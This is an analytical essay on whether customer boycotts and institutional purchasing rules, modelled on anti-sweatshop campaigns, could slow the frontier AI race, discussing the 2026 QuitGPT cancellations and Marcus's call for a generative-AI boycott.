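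Campaigners against the AI race would welcome some of these side effects. Lower investment was bad for Indonesians who needed work, but someone who wants OpenAI to build more slowly would be glad to see it invest less. Nike's move to Vietnam is a more worrying precedent, because customers who pressure one AI developer may likewise only shift the work elsewhere.

### Universities and cities as buyers

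Unlike shoppers, institutions can write their demands into contracts. The International Labor Rights Forum's *SweatFree Communities* lists 7 American states, 45 cities and 118 school districts that have adopted policies or resolutions against buying sweatshop goods. Such policies are much harder to enforce than to adopt. After San Francisco passed its rule in 2005, no supplier could meet the standard, so in effect they all received waivers.

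In 2007 San Francisco began scoring bids instead. The San Francisco Sweatfree Procurement Advisory Group's *Annual Report 2016-2017* (2022) explains that suppliers could earn 30 of 100 points for fully disclosing their supply chains and 15 for guaranteeing the city's right to inspect factories. This encouraged disclosure, but a low score did not rule anyone out. One supplier scored 46.9 and still had a contract for police uniforms worth $596,000 a year. The advisory group wanted a minimum score below which the city would reject a bid.

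At the end of 2017 the rule covered nine contracts worth about $11 million, a tiny part of the clothing market. The Worker Rights Consortium investigated five factories for the city between 2007 and 2015, with mixed results. A Mexican factory agreed to fix most of its problems, but the city placed no more orders there for unrelated reasons, so the investigators could not go back to check whether it had. A factory in the Dominican Republic broke its promises, and the city eventually stopped buying from the supplier that refused to press the factory. In Honduras, a contractor agreed to ten improvements, including enrolling workers in the national health scheme.

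The city has continued this work, and its *Sweatfree Contracting Ordinance* page lists factory reports up to September 2025. The City of San Francisco's *Advisory Group Minutes* (2026) record that San Francisco and Los Angeles were both buying clothes from the same Ethiopian factory through a wholesaler, SanMar. Each city contacted its vendor about violations at the factory, and SanMar then raised the claims with the factory. A hospital network that gets its AI through a record supplier could similarly raise concerns with that supplier, which could then take them to the AI company.

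Universities won a bigger victory against Russell Athletic, which made sportswear with their names on it. In October 2008 Russell announced it would close a unionised factory in Honduras that employed 1,200 workers. The Worker Rights Consortium investigated and concluded that hostility to the union had motivated the decision. More than 100 universities cut ties with Russell. In November 2009 its parent company, Fruit of the Loom, agreed to open a new factory for the dismissed workers, give them substantial back pay and let union representatives into all its Honduran factories.

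The new factory lasted about fifteen years. In February 2025, reports said Fruit of the Loom would close it and another unionised plant, affecting more than 3,000 workers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Honduras*, the company has closed or plans to close five of its six garment factories in the country, and the remaining one has no union. Alta Gracia, a Dominican factory that supplied universities and paid 2.5 times the usual garment wage, opened in 2010 and shut in 2021. In *Alta Gracia Workers Have Received Their Severance, on Time and in Full* (2021), the Consortium says universities' support helped the factory survive for more than a decade, and describes lasting gains in workers' housing, education and health. In these cases, organised buyers improved thousands of lives but did not change how the industry competes.

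### The ChatGPT cancellations of 2026

AI companies have faced one large customer revolt so far. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models unless it agreed not to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Euronews (2026) reported that QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, accused OpenAI's chief executive of putting everyone at risk "for the sake of his company's profits".

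QuitGPT thought OpenAI was vulnerable. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, it argued that ChatGPT was losing market share, that OpenAI was losing three times as much as it earned, and that many users did not know about the alternatives. Protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco offices on 3 March. Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'* (2026) describes their main demand as a public, legally binding commitment to take no part in developing mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They objected to what the government might do with OpenAI's models, not to how fast the company was building them.

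Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence how many people left ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, but free downloads don't show how many people cancelled subscriptions. Tom's Guide's *The 'QuitGPT' movement gains steam* warned that those announcing cancellations online might be a vocal minority. Even a million cancellations at $20 a month would have cost OpenAI $240 million a year, or 0.6% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June, and OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter. The boycott might have slowed OpenAI's growth, but it plainly did not ruin the company.

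It is also unclear what the campaign won. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the deal that it would prohibit domestic mass surveillance and keep humans responsible for the use of force. He made these promises before most of the cancellations, and the protesters evidently thought they were not enough. Many OpenAI employees had also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, and according to Fortune, some of Altman's posts that weekend seemed meant to calm them. It would therefore be hard to credit customers alone for any later concession.

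### Switching and abstaining

Many of the critics urged ChatGPT users to move to Claude. Suppose a million people cancel a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription, 900,000 of them subscribe to Claude at the same price, and 100,000 stop paying for AI. OpenAI loses $240 million a year and Anthropic gains $216 million. Frontier developers as a group lose only $24 million, a tenth of OpenAI's loss.

Switching still makes sense when the complaint is about one company's conduct and a rival behaves better. Anthropic risked its government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms and gained users as a result, so other developers may conclude that refusing such terms can attract users. Russell Athletic was in OpenAI's position. The universities wanted it to treat its workers properly, and did not mind if students bought sweatshirts from another company in the meantime.

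But a customer who objects to the race itself still funds it after switching to Anthropic, which is one of the leading competitors. Switching may even speed up the race, since OpenAI responded to Anthropic's lead among business customers with new models and steep price cuts. Customers can reduce the money going into the race only if enough of them spend less on frontier AI altogether.

### Marcus's case for a boycott

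In September 2026 Marcus called for a boycott of generative AI as a whole. He argues that the frontier developers have no serious plan for making their systems safe and never asked for the public's consent. He once hoped that the US Senate would act, but no substantial measure has come to a vote, and he thinks the White House is too close to OpenAI. He therefore leans towards a boycott as a last resort.

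He thinks human beings live in too many places, and would fight back too hard, for machines to wipe them out, so his case does not depend on extinction. He fears AI-designed pathogens, wars that start or escalate through AI-generated disinformation, and hacking that destroys critical infrastructure. In his view, current models are a problem because they are unreliable, not because they are too clever, and companies are giving them more and more power anyway. A buyer who finds talk of extinction far-fetched could accept all of this.

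Marcus would end the boycott once developers had "their house in order". Until then, he wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust to follow human values, and to stop giving such systems access to the internet. He sees two technical solutions: making large language models reliable, or starting again with deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input.

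These conditions are harder to use than the universities' demands on Russell. Everyone could see whether the Honduran workers had a factory to go back to, but people will disagree about when an AI model has become trustworthy. Determinism would not settle the question, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. A boycott with no agreed end point gives a developer little reason to make partial improvements, since the developer cannot tell whether they would bring any customers back. The demand about internet access is much more definite, and a campaign could begin with it.

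Marcus expects people to object that China will carry on if America slows down. He replies that America should make a deal with China. That may well be the right policy, but customers cannot negotiate a treaty, so his answer relies on the same government whose inaction led him to propose a boycott. The boycott could still help if it persuaded politicians that voters wanted a deal. It would then work as a political protest, and the number of people who took part would matter more than the lost revenue.

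### Would people really give it up?

Some critics of AI think a boycott cannot work. Cecile, a programmer and environmentalist who expects terrible harm from the technology, writes in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026) that "we cannot boycott it out of existence". Cecile grants that refusing to use AI might help a little, but wants critics to accept that the technology is here to stay.

This is convincing as an objection to abolishing AI, because models people have already downloaded will keep working whether or not anyone pays for new ones. But slowing the race requires much less, since developers still have to find money for the next frontier model. The sweatshop campaigns likewise raised wages in Indonesia without ending sweatshops.

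The bigger doubt is whether enough people would take part. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) quotes Cyrus Beschloss, whose personal-data marketplace sells data for AI training, as saying that people who call themselves anti-AI are all using it. He offered no survey to support this. The article does cite a finding that 49% of American adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and that about a quarter use them daily. It adds that surveys regularly find growing numbers of Americans more concerned than excited about AI.

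These figures don't show that critics are hypocrites, because if half of all adults use chatbots, many of the worried people could be in the other half. Using a chatbot today also doesn't show that someone would refuse to join a boycott. A worried lawyer may keep her subscription because cancelling alone would achieve nothing and put her behind her colleagues, but still be willing to cancel if most of them did too. A useful survey would ask people whether they would stop paying if a million others promised to do the same, and then check how many kept their word.

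Businesses, which provide most of the developers' revenue, would be harder to persuade than private users. A company that gives up AI while its competitors keep it may lose customers. Nike's shoppers had an easier choice because they could buy another brand of shoes without giving anything up.

### Cheaper models from elsewhere

Companies that stop paying American developers may not stop using AI. Several Chinese developers release models with downloadable weights, so anyone can copy a model and run it on their own or rented computers. If a boycott or a costly safety rule made Claude less attractive, some buyers would presumably download one of these models instead.

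Switching from Anthropic to a downloaded Chinese model could still slow the race somewhat. A company that runs the model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing, so Anthropic loses revenue without a rival gaining it. However, widespread use helps the Chinese developer attract investors and paying customers, and American developers could cite the competition as a reason for lighter rules. The buyer also loses its influence over safety, because it can threaten to leave Anthropic but has no contract with a developer whose model it downloaded for free.

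### What would slow the race instead of moving it?

Buyers have the best chance if they ask every supplier for the same thing at once. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, tested a version of this in Bangladesh, where 29 multinational clothing companies agreed to enforce a local law requiring factories to have safety committees. Boudreau randomly chose half of 84 supplier factories for enforcement in an experiment that ran for nearly a year. The chosen factories complied more, and stronger committees brought small improvements in safety, with no loss of wages, jobs or productivity. But badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

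The AI equivalent would be for many large customers to insist on the same safety measure from every frontier developer, and to apply it to downloadable models too. They could plausibly require outside testing before release, because customers can check whether it took place. Customers would need to set a firm minimum, since San Francisco's experience suggests that only ranking suppliers lets a low-ranked one win on price. The minimum also has to be achievable. If a hospital would buy only from a developer that could prove its future models were controllable, no developer would qualify, and the hospital would probably grant itself a waiver.

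Testing slows the race only if a bad result delays the model's release. A delay could cost a developer much more than better wages cost Nike, because customers move quickly to whichever company has the newest model. No developer will want to wait alone, and few customers will want to be the only ones using an older model. An agreement among buyers could address both fears by taking effect only when enough of them had signed. It would need about 1,600 average large customers to represent 10% of Anthropic's revenue, which is a lot of companies to organise. Legislation would be more thorough, since it would also bind developers and customers who had never signed.

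Researchers will find it hard to measure whether any of this works. Harrison and Scorse compared factories that activists targeted with many that they left alone, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and pressure on one affects the rest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's subscription records could at least show how many people cancelled ChatGPT in March 2026, how many of them then paid for Claude, and how many came back. A purchasing group could also copy Boudreau's design by putting safety terms into a randomly chosen half of its AI contracts and comparing the suppliers a year later. Researchers will find it hardest to learn whether a frontier developer would ever postpone a model because its customers asked.
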